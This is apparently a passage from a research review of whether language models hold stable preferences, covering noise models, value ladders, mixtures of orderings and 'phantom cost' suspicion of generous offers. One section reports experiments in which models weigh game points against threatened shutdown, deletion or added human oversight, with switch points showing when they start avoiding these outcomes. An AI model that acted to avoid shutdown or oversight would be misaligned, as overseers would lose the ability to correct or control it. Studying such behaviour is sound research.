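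The word "constructed" also covers cases that researchers may want to keep apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings of answers to help train a model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes among raters who weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts, raters who have no underlying preference, and raters whose answers follow irrelevant features such as the order of the options. It argues that random utility models, which include the noise models of the previous section, don't separate these cases. Similarly, when such a model fits a language model's answers well, the fit doesn't show which kind of variation produced them.

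### Threats in a points game

Mikaelson and colleagues looked for disorder within single sequences. They reused the points game of Keeling and colleagues, in which option 3 pays the most. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a stated harm: reduced GPU power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The size of the harm or reward ranged from rank 0 (none) to rank 10. Eight models answered each prompt 50 times at each rank, giving 550 calls for each of the 48 combinations of model and version.

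For each combination, the researchers fitted the same kind of logistic curve as Keeling and colleagues and calculated its switch point, −β₀/β₁. They also classified the curve's shape, using the proportion *p*ᵣ of calls at rank *r* in which the model chose the primary option (for the harms, this is 3, the option that maximises points). The classification uses the change from each rank to the next, Δᵣ = *p*ᵣ₊₁ − *p*ᵣ, and the range, which is the highest *p*ᵣ minus the lowest.

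- A "gradual" transition never changes direction, has a range of at least 0.15, and has changes Δᵣ whose standard deviation is below 0.1.
- A "binary switch" never changes direction, has a range of at least 0.20, and includes a jump of more than 0.3.
- "Minimal change" means that no jump reaches 0.05.
- "Unstable" covers every other curve.

These labels help sort the results into four tiers. The top three require a statistically significant effect of rank (p < 0.05) and a minimum effect size *d*, which is the difference between the average *p*ᵣ at ranks 0–5 and at ranks 6–10, divided by a pooled standard deviation. An "adaptive" trade-off needs *d* above 0.8 and a gradual transition. A "threshold-based" one needs *d* above 0.5 and either a gradual transition or a binary switch. A "weak" one needs only *d* above 0.2, and everything else counts as "no trade-off". Mikaelson and colleagues treat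 only the adaptive and threshold-based tiers as coherent, and acknowledge that some of the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Rank had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations. The researchers count 15 with a switch point inside the tested range, but their coefficient table contains 16. Only five combinations (10.4%) were coherent, one adaptive and four threshold-based. Another 17 were weak, and 26 showed no trade-off. Twenty-two curves (45.8%) were unstable.

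Two models' responses to the threat of deletion show how much depends on the shape of the curve.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Switch point | 4.50 | 3.89 |
| Slope β₁ | −4.63 | −0.95 |
| Range | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect size *d* | 2.89 | 2.26 |
| Transition | Binary switch | Unstable |
| Tier | Threshold-based | Weak |

The two models' switch points are less than one rank apart, and both models went from always choosing 3 at one rank to never choosing it at another. Sonnet 4.5 switched in a single step, always choosing 3 up to rank 4 (a stated 40% chance of deletion) and never from rank 5 upwards. A perfect step has no finite best-fitting slope, so the value of −4.63 shows only that the slope is very steep. GPT-4o's choices followed the same trend more loosely. Each extra rank cut the fitted odds of choosing 3 by about 60%, but the curve failed the tests for an orderly transition.

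Mikaelson and colleagues interpret Sonnet 4.5's behaviour as weighing the risk of deletion against the points. A cruder rule, such as avoiding any harm with a probability of 50% or more, would produce the same step whatever the points were worth. The model's other switch points also seem odd if it has a single ranking of harms. It accepted a 40% chance of deletion for one extra point, but its switch point for reduced GPU power was only 1.42 on a scale that ended at the worst reduction imaginable. This is not a contradiction, because the two scales aren't directly comparable.

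The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures. They suggest that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro make trade-offs fairly generally, that the Claude models respond to particular triggers, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo show no stable way of deciding.

The 26 combinations with no trade-off are poor evidence that models lack a stable preference. The researchers labelled the transition "minimal change" in 21 of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates didn't change in any category. A model that chooses 3 every time is following the instruction to maximise points, and its answers are stable. Its threshold may lie beyond the end of the scale, or it may not treat the threat as real.

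The 22 unstable curves are more relevant, but "unstable" doesn't always mean a reversal. If a model chose 3 in 100%, 72%, 44% and 16% of calls at ranks 0 to 3 and stayed at 16% thereafter, its curve would never rise, but it would still count as unstable because it falls too unevenly to be gradual and has no jump above 0.3. The rule also makes no allowance for sampling noise. One extra choice of 3 in 50 calls is enough to break monotonicity, so some of the 22 curves may be labelled unstable because of chance. All 17 weak combinations were unstable despite having a significant trend, which suggests that the models often responded to the size of the threat without producing a regular curve.

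In the one adaptive case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smooth curve for restricted capabilities, but the prompt for that category described rank 10 as "the longest shutdown imaginable", which matches the wording of the shutdown prompt. The curve passes every test in the study, yet it is unclear whether it measures aversion to lost capabilities, to shutdown or just to larger numbers. People who think there is no stable preference to measure could fairly cite it as a case where the answers don't justify the curve's label.

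### Value ladders

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a much larger set of sequences. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study, which had found coherent preferences, and made each one better or worse in steps. This gave a ladder of seven tiers, T1 to T7, with the original outcome in the middle. In the happiness ladder, for example, T1 is a faint flicker of contentment and T7 is the most intense happiness a person has ever felt, each lasting ten minutes.

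A reversal is informative only if the order of the tiers is clear. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 audited all 146. A ladder was kept only if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons and recovered the exact order from a shuffled list. GPT-5.5 also looked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. One hundred ladders passed. The researchers had already excluded 17 outcomes in which someone receives a sum of money, from $1 to $100 million, because these vary only in quantity. As a result, none of the ladders is a plain sequence of payments, which would have the least disputable order.

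Each model then compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. Each pair appeared 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome over one fixed statement as the tier rose. The "strict monotonicity" that Ajavi and colleagues measure allows flat stretches, despite its name. In a separate test, the models compared the tiers of each ladder with one another.

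In the direct test, the models chose the higher tier 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves against fixed statements were strictly monotonic. *Incoherent Values?*, a summary by MINT, the research group behind the study, gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between ten minutes of human happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model chose happiness less often at T4 than at T3, and less often at T7 than at T6.

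Together, the two tests show why a fall can be a sign of incoherence. If a model prefers T4 to T3 when it sees both, T3 to the alligator, and the alligator to T4, its preferences form a cycle, which no ranking can reproduce. But a fall creates such a cycle only if the rate of choosing happiness drops from above one half to below it. A model whose rate drops from 90% to 70% fails the monotonicity test but still prefers happiness to the alligator at both tiers. The 40.5% of curves that fail therefore do not all indicate cycles.

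Scores ranged from 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text. The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Strictly monotonic, reasoning off | Strictly monotonic, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
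| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning raised the score of every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid, and models in the GPT-5.4 family gained by far the most. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings.

Some of the high monotonicity scores may reflect insensitivity to the tiers rather than coherent preferences. A model that chooses the fixed statement over every tier produces a flat curve at zero, which counts as monotonic. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score but the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable upward trend, at 58%, and its average curve was nearly flat. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised monotonicity but reduced the share of curves with such a trend. Mikaelson and colleagues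 would have counted flat curves as showing no trade-off, so the two studies could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

The scores also varied by topic. With reasoning off, average monotonicity was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning on, the first two rose only slightly, to 39% and 43%, while life and species rose to 89%.

Ajavi and colleagues found some structure in the answers. They fitted a model to 80% of the tier and statement pairs and used it to predict choices in the rest. Knowing the tier improved the predictions significantly for about 95% of the ladders, so the language models do respond to how good an outcome is. The researchers call this "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent valuation, meaning that the language models reproduce patterns in their training data, including its contradictions. This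 result rules out the most extreme version of the no-preference view, in which the answers are arbitrary, but not the version in which their general direction is stable but the threshold is unstable.

### Whether noise could explain the failures

Ajavi and colleagues argue that noise is the wrong explanation because the individual choices were decisive. Most win rates were close to 0 or 1, yet the choices contradicted one another across tiers. They suggest that a stable preference with noise should produce win rates closer to one half where the choices conflict.

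The temperature setting undermines much of this argument. At temperature 0, a model repeats the same one-letter answer even when the underlying scores are very close, so ten identical answers in each order don't show a firm preference. But random token sampling also can't have caused the reversals in models answering without reasoning. If noise caused those reversals, it must have come from the prompt rather than from variation between calls.

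The noise model can accommodate this with one more term. Let *w* stand for the exact wording, and let *η*(*w*) be an accidental push towards accepting or refusing that stays the same whenever the model sees that wording. The model accepts if

*v*(*x*) − *c* + *η*(*w*) + *sε* > 0.

Extra calls average out *ε* but leave *η*(*w*) unchanged, so a reversal caused by wording persists however often the researcher repeats the prompt. Averaging over many wordings would remove it, provided that *v*(*x*) exists and rises with the offer. The two views are therefore quite close. If wording effects are small compared with the differences in *v*(*x*), the model has a stable preference that wording slightly obscures. But if they are so large that each new set of paraphrases gives a different threshold, it isn't clear what it would add to say that the model has a stable preference.

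The other argument, from Ajavi and colleagues, is that incoherence is concentrated in religion and personal freedom, whereas noisy preference alone would spread it evenly across topics. People disagree about these two topics, and the training data presumably contains conflicting views on them.

However, noise can cause more failures on some topics than on others, because it changes answers most often when options are close in value. Suppose that wording adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to every comparison. An outcome worth 3 units more than the fixed statement would lose under about 0.1% of wordings, and one worth 0.5 units more would lose under about 31%. On religion and personal freedom, the models may value many outcomes about the same as the fixed statements, or value neighbouring tiers nearly equally. The researchers acknowledge that the models may not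 distinguish between some neighbouring tiers.

The comparison between topics also rests on very few ladders. Only one of the 100 concerns religion, three concern personal freedom and four concern life and species. The religion ladder produces many curves across 30 fixed statements and 16 model configurations, but an awkward phrase in one of its tiers would affect all of them.

A difference can be obvious when two options are side by side and hard to use when each appears alone, so the 97.3% accuracy in direct comparisons may not carry over to offers that include only one tier. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, presumably because they had no sense of whether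 1,000 jobs was a lot, while people who saw both favoured the second. Similarly, a model that compares T6 and T7 directly only has to identify the more intense happiness. When it compares each with the life of an alligator in a separate call, the answer also depends on how much that intensity is worth, and the model may have no settled value for it.

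## The view that a model holds several preferences and samples among them

A model that gives contradictory answers may have several settled preferences instead of none. On this view, the model samples one complete ordering of the options on each call and answers according to it. Each ordering is consistent, but the orderings differ between calls, so the pooled answers can look incoherent.

It is plausible that a model holds several preferences, because it learns from text by millions of people who disagree. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises an argument by Andreas that models learn to represent the agents who produced this text, and that a prompt conditions the model on a particular one. If the prompt doesn't determine which one, random sampling could. In a model that reasons before answering, an early remark that an offer looks like a scam could commit the rest of the reply to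 one outlook. A one-token answer has no earlier text to do this, so the model's probabilities would have to blend the preferences, for example by giving "accept" a 60% chance because 60% of the relevant writers would accept.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century how consistent orderings can add up to an inconsistent whole. Suppose three voters rank three options from best to worst:

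- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although no individual voter's do. A model that used each ranking in a third of its calls would produce the same cycle in its most frequent choices.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any single ordering can satisfy at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". Averaging over orderings therefore gives

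P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

which psychologists call the triangle inequality. Condorcet's voters reach the limit exactly, with three probabilities of two thirds. If a model made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the sum would be 2.7, and no mixture of orderings could explain it. Regenwetter and colleagues relied on this inequality in their reanalysis of human choices.

### Testing for more than one ordering

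The most direct evidence for this view in language models comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task several times each, under four prompt wordings and in both orders, with the options labelled by random letters. Two of the wordings assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

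Chawla and colleagues first asked whether one ordering with noise could explain the answers. Write p*ᵢⱼ* for the probability that a model chooses item *i* over item *j*. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that

if p*ᵢⱼ* ≥ ½ and p*ⱼₖ* ≥ ½, then p*ᵢₖ* ≥ max(p*ᵢⱼ*, p*ⱼₖ*).

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a model that chooses *i* over *j* 70% of the time and *j* over *k* 80% of the time must choose *i* over *k* at least 80% of the time. Tversky's weak version requires only 50%. The strong version holds whenever each item has one fixed value and all the errors are independent draws from the same distribution. The choice probability then depends only on the gap in value, and the gap between *i* and *k* is the sum of the other two gaps.

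To measure violations, the researchers sorted the items by Borda count, which is an item's average rate of being chosen against all the others. For every three items *i*, *j*, *k* in that order, they calculated the shortfall

max(max(p*ᵢⱼ*, p*ⱼₖ*) − p*ᵢₖ*, 0)

and averaged the results. Rates of 70%, 80% and 65% would give a shortfall of 0.15. A finite number of calls produces some shortfall by chance, so the researchers needed a null model for comparison. Adapting a method from Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, they fitted a curve that predicts each choice rate from the gap in Borda counts. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell and passed through one half at a gap of zero. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from it with the original numbers of calls.

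The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. The same was true when the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order, so pooling different prompts cannot fully explain the excess. But the median excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

This counts against noise of a constant size, but not against every version of the noise view. Chawla and colleagues include the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted among the models that must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but it can violate that rule because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose three items are worth 2, 1 and 0, with error standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The Thurstone model then predicts that the first is chosen over the second 92% of the time, the second over the third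 58% of the time, and the first over the third 65% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 92%, so the rule is broken even though there is only one underlying ordering. GPT-OSS 20B is a harder case for the noise view. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, a cycle that breaks even Tversky's weak rule.

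### How many orderings the models seemed to have

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. A Bradley–Terry model is the logistic form of the independent-noise model, and the mixture has several, each with its own scores:

p*ᵢⱼ* = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + exp(−(θ*ᵢₖ* − θ*ⱼₖ*)))].

Here *k* labels the component, π*ₖ* is the share of calls assigned to it, θ*ᵢₖ* is its score for item *i*, and α*ₖ* is the chance that its choice is random. The researchers added α*ₖ* because models often decline to make hard choices and may state that they are picking randomly.

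The fit allowed up to five components. The researchers summarised the weights as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π*ₖ* log π*ₖ*), which is 1 if one component produces every answer and 2 if two each produce half. Human answers to the Moral Machine split 59%, 26% and 15% among three components, for an effective number of 2.57. The models' results follow, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure converged poorly.

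| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

One ordering was enough in eight of the 28 cases and nearly enough in a ninth. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on the Moral Machine, and it favoured children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. This ordering resembled the largest human component, while the second-largest favoured doctors and executives.

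A model can produce several orderings without holding several sets of values. Four models had more than two effective components when ranking cities by population, which is a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st out of 50 in its main component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

A model with more parameters almost always fits its own data better, so the researchers also tested predictions. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the rest, and repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as one Bradley–Terry model, with or without the random-choice term. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on cities and jokes. Chawla and colleagues attribute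 the small gains to language models having close to one ordering on those two tasks, but their own estimates of the number of orderings reach 4.86 for cities and 3.49 for jokes. A high count evidently doesn't guarantee that the extra orderings improve predictions.

The highest counts are the least reliable. In simulations with one, two, three or five known orderings, the procedure recovered the orderings least accurately when there were five, especially if they were similar. It also failed when most choices were random. The counts for DeepSeek-R1 14B (4.89) and OLMo 3 7B (4.86) are close to five, the maximum the fit allowed. These models may have many more orderings, or no small set of orderings, which would bring them close to having no stable preference.

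Even unlimited data would leave some ambiguity. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise choices among five or more items determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, apart from exceptional parameter values. This guarantee depends on assuming that each component is a Bradley–Terry model. If half of a model's calls use the order A, B, C and half use C, B, A, it chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time. So does a model that uses all six possible orders equally often, or one that picks either option at random with equal probability. Repeating one question reveals even less. Getting several answers known to come from the same component would help, for instance by asking several questions in one call, although the model might then adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones.

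### Two meanings of "random utility"

Chawla and colleagues describe their first test as a rejection of random utility models, by which they mean models with one fixed value per item and independent errors. Economists use the term for any model based on a probability distribution over strict rankings, as *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) explains. A mixture of orderings is therefore a random utility model in the economists' sense, but the test is not evidence against it.

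Independent-noise models also imply a distribution over rankings, because each draw of the errors gives the options total values that put them in some order. If no distribution over rankings fits a language model's choices, that counts against both the noise view and the view that the model samples among several preferences. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. Each model chose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, with 2,000 calls per menu and the items in random order. The test rejected every distribution over rankings for both models.

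That result is a serious problem for treating these models as having preferences over watches, but it is harder to apply to offer sequences. The test used more than 17 million calls per model, so it can detect very small departures. Many of the menus were also long, and a model may handle a list of fifteen watches differently from a pair. In an offer sequence, the model only has to accept or refuse each offer.

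### What a mixture predicts for an offer sequence

Suppose that component *k* answers a fraction *wₖ* of calls and accepts an offer of size *x* with probability *pₖ*(*x*). The acceptance curve is the weighted average

P(*x*) = Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* *pₖ*(*x*).

Now compare an offer *x* with a better offer *y*. If the weights are the same at both,

P(*y*) − P(*x*) = Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* [*pₖ*(*y*) − *pₖ*(*x*)].

If every component is at least as likely to accept *y* as *x*, no term in this sum is negative, so P(*y*) cannot be lower than P(*x*). A fixed mixture of monotonic components is therefore monotonic. Condorcet's paradox doesn't arise here because it requires voters who rank the options in different orders. These components all rank more money above less and differ only in how much is enough for them to accept.

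If each component has a sharp threshold, P(*x*) is the total weight of the components whose thresholds are at or below *x*. Many scattered thresholds give a smooth, shallow curve much like the one independent noise produces, while two thresholds far apart give a plateau between them. In the invented example below, one component accepts any offer of $50 or more, and the other accepts only offers of $50,000 or more.

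| Offer | Low-threshold component | High-threshold component | Acceptance, weights fixed at 60% and 40% | Weight of low-threshold component if weights shift | Acceptance if weights shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Refuses | Refuses | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| $100 | Accepts | Refuses | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| $1,000 | Accepts | Refuses | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| $10,000 | Accepts | Refuses | 60% | 30% | 30% |
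| $100,000 | Accepts | Accepts | 100% | 30% | 100% |

With fixed weights, two replicates disagree 48% of the time at every offer from $100 to $10,000, whereas under the noise view they would disagree mainly near the threshold. The overall threshold is also sensitive to the weights. It is $50 in this example, but it would rise to $50,000 if the weight of the low-threshold component fell from 60% to 45%, even if neither component changed.

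The last two columns show how a real reversal can occur. The offer affects which component answers, and at $10,000 the high-threshold component takes over most of the calls. Acceptance falls from 90% to 30%, although both components are monotonic. Symmetric noise that grows with the stakes could not take it below one half. With weights that depend on the offer, the difference between two acceptance rates has two parts:

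P(*y*) − P(*x*) = Σ*ₖ* *wₖ*(*y*) [*pₖ*(*y*) − *pₖ*(*x*)] + Σ*ₖ* [*wₖ*(*y*) − *wₖ*(*x*)] *pₖ*(*x*).

The first sum cannot be negative if the components are monotonic. The second sum is negative when weight moves towards components that had a lower probability of accepting *x*, and the curve falls if this sum is larger in magnitude than the first.

The weights could plausibly shift in this way. In the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many characters, and later training and the context together shape which one it expresses. *R²A* (2026) writes this as a probability distribution over personas that depends on the task and context, and the size of an offer is part of the context. A prompt offering $10,000 for a tedious task might well bring out a more suspicious character than a prompt offering $100.

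If the weights can shift between offers, a mixture of preferences can fit any set of acceptance rates. For example, one component that always accepts and another that always refuses will fit perfectly if the weight of the first is set to the observed acceptance rate at each offer, but this fit gives no information about the model. This kind of explanation needs evidence, apart from the acceptance rates, that a different component produced the answers at $10,000.

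### Other explanations for the extra orderings

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders. They repeated the transitivity test within each condition, but not the mixture fit. Suppose a model ranks jokes one way when told that it is a comedian and another way otherwise. Its pooled answers would form a perfect two-component mixture even if it gave the same answer every time a given prompt was repeated, because the prompt, rather than chance, would determine the ranking.

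Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show that pooling can be misleading. They had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven principles such as loyalty and fairness, and read the answer probabilities directly. Each model judged six groups of violations in two presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of orderings. But when they averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted a mixture, including the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of whose individual sets did. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

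More of the individual sets, 36 of 60, were compatible with a single majority ordering than with a mixture. Neither condition implies the other, even though a mixture sounds more permissive. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, its majority choices are transitive. No mixture can produce these rates, because every ordering in it must put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Some of the failures may be very small, since choosing A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time, already breaks the triangle inequality. Still, the failures count against independent noise as well as against a mixture.

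Choices between gambles fit mixtures of preferences much more often. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 open-weight models and found that about nine in ten sets of choices were consistent with a mixture. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the fit improved as they raised the temperature. They attribute the improvement to choice probabilities moving towards one half, which a mixture can always reproduce.

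Song and colleagues' results also suggest that a single fixed rule can produce cycles. Their gambles ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone might take the larger prize when the chances are similar and the better chance when they differ a lot. This rule favours each gamble over the next one in the sequence, but the last over the first, which makes a cycle. Of the cycles in the models' majority choices, 222 went in the direction this rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. Ranyard and Taylor found that a model of people comparing lotteries attribute by attribute fitted most individuals' choices very well. A mixture cannot reproduce the choices of a language model that follows such a rule consistently, because those choices violate the triangle inequality, but it can perfectly fit the choices of one that follows the rule only slightly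 more often than not. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several attributes as a possible cause of intransitivity but did not test it against their mixture.

They also acknowledge that they cannot separate several orderings from correlated errors. An error that raised the scores of all the children in the Moral Machine at once would look much like a switch to a more protective ordering. In some cases, a mixture also doesn't explain the cycles. OLMo 3 7B had one effective component on half-lives, yet its median excess shortfall was 0.077, among the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture must have produced those violations, and it could have produced violations in the other cases too.

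Even where the extra components are real, they may not be personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses that word only for a stable profile that an observer can identify again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A fitted component is only a list of 50 scores on one task. If a model adopted one persona and kept it, reminders of its earlier choices should make later ones more consistent. When Song and colleagues gave 12 models a record of their last ten choices, the average number of sets that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 out of 30 to 16.7. This counts against a persistent persona, but not decisively, because the record contained the more probable answer to each question and so may have combined answers from different orderings.

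Chawla and colleagues make no claim about mechanism, but they suggest looking for independent traces of the components in the models' reasoning or internal activations. In an offer sequence, such a trace would be another difference between the calls where the model refuses $10,000 and the rest, for example reasoning that raises a suspicion of fraud before the answer.

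## The view that a consistent preference can reverse at higher stakes

A model can accept $1,000, refuse $10,000 and still have one consistent preference, because the two offers may differ in more than the sum. If a stranger offers $20 for help with moving a box, most people see an odd job. If the stranger offers $20,000, they wonder whether the box holds something illegal or dangerous. Someone can take the first offer and refuse the second without liking money any less. On this view, the dip in the acceptance curve is real and recurs in fresh calls, and it is a mistake to assume that a larger sum always makes a better offer.

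At least four mechanisms could produce such a dip:

- A very large offer looks like a trick or a test, so the model discounts the payment.
- A large offer implies that the task is worse than the prompt describes.
- Payment turns a duty or a favour into a trade, which removes the original reason for doing it.
- Large stakes trigger a trained rule of caution, such as refusing anything that resembles fraud.

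### When suspicion outweighs the money

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability, by the model's estimate, that the payer will honour an offer of size *x*. As before, *v*(*x*) is the value of the payment and *c* is the cost of the task, which the model bears whether or not the money arrives. The model accepts if

*q*(*x*) · *v*(*x*) − *c* > 0.

The first term shrinks as the offer grows wherever

−*q*′/*q* > *v*′/*v*,

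that is, wherever belief falls proportionally faster than value rises. If value is proportional to the sum, a tenfold increase makes the deal worse only if *q* drops by more than 90%. If value rises with the logarithm of the sum, a much smaller drop is enough. In this invented example, *v*(*x*) is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the sum and *c* is 15. The last column adds logistic noise of constant size (*s* = 3).

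| Offer | *v*(*x*) | *q*(*x*) | *q*(*x*)*v*(*x*) − *c* | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 0.99 | −5.1 | 15% |
| $100 | 20 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 79% |
| $1,000 | 30 | 0.90 | 12.0 | 98% |
| $10,000 | 40 | 0.30 | −3.0 | 27% |
| $100,000 | 50 | 0.05 | −12.5 | 2% |

Between $1,000 and $10,000, the value of the payment rises by a third, but *q* falls by two thirds. Acceptance drops well below one half, which symmetric noise that grows with the stakes cannot produce.

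A trick may also do harm beyond the unpaid work. If that harm is *L*, the condition becomes *q*(*x*)*v*(*x*) − (1 − *q*(*x*))*L* − *c* > 0. In the example, the model would accept $10,000 if *q* were above 0.375 when *L* = 0, or above 0.58 when *L* = 20.

The other mechanisms change different parts of the formula. If a larger payment implies a worse task, *c* becomes *c*(*x*), and acceptance falls wherever *c*(*x*) rises faster than *v*(*x*). If payment displaces a sense of duty worth *m*, the model accepts the unpaid task when *m* > *c* but the paid one only when *v*(*x*) > *c*, so a small payment can turn acceptance into refusal. Under a trained rule, the model refuses in a fraction *r*(*x*) of calls whatever the payment is worth, as if it had a lapse rate that depended on the offer. Acceptance then falls if *r*(*x*) rises quickly enough.

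### Suspiciously generous offers

People sometimes turn down offers because they seem too good. The psychologist Andrew Vonasch and colleagues use the term "phantom costs" for the hidden drawbacks that people imagine in such offers. *Study shows people reject freebies and cheap deals*, the researchers' own account in Inside Retail, covers ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. In one, the researchers offered to pay people to eat a cookie. Some participants wondered whether someone had poisoned it or spat on it, and others expected to owe a favour. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people see overly good deals as too good to be true*, people were also less likely to eat an ice cream sandwich when offered $2 to eat it than when offered nothing.

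Those two experiments compare some money with none. Others varied the size of a benefit, which is closer to an offer sequence. They involved construction wages, cheap flights and money for accepting a lift home. Scientific American reports that in each case people became less likely to accept once the gain passed a threshold. The University of Canterbury's *Sweet deals raise suspicions, Canterbury-led study shows* reports that wages slightly above normal attracted people, while very high ones put them off. An experimenter would see the same reversal between two positive sums if a model took $1,000 and refused $10,000.

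People's reasons mix the first two mechanisms. A poisoned cookie would make the task worse than described, and an unspoken favour would make the deal a kind of trick. Both suspicions depend on the offer being unexplained. The British Psychological Society's *Overly good deals put us off* reports that distrustful people inferred more phantom costs and that an explanation made people more willing to accept. For the cheap flights, the explanation was uncomfortable seats, which probably worked by replacing an open-ended worry with a small, known drawback. The Institute for Public Relations reports that this explanation increased interest tenfold.

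The same suspicion arises when a machine makes the offer. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) tied it to unreasonably generous offers, and *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) found that a plausible explanation reduces it. The recipients in all of these experiments were people. A language model is trained on many warnings about scams and might well respond in the same way, but that needs separate evidence.

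### When payment changes what is being chosen

Money can also reduce acceptance without arousing suspicion. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) traces the idea to Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying blood donors makes people less willing to donate. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that a payment simply adds to altruistic motives, so that the total motive is *m* + *v*(*x*) in the notation above. Titmuss thought that paying would shrink *m*.

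Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this by asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. According to the summary in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), offering compensation cut acceptance from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in one of 206. The amount made no difference, which favours the view that payment itself changed the question residents thought they were answering. If they had taken the money as a sign of danger, larger sums should have worried them more.

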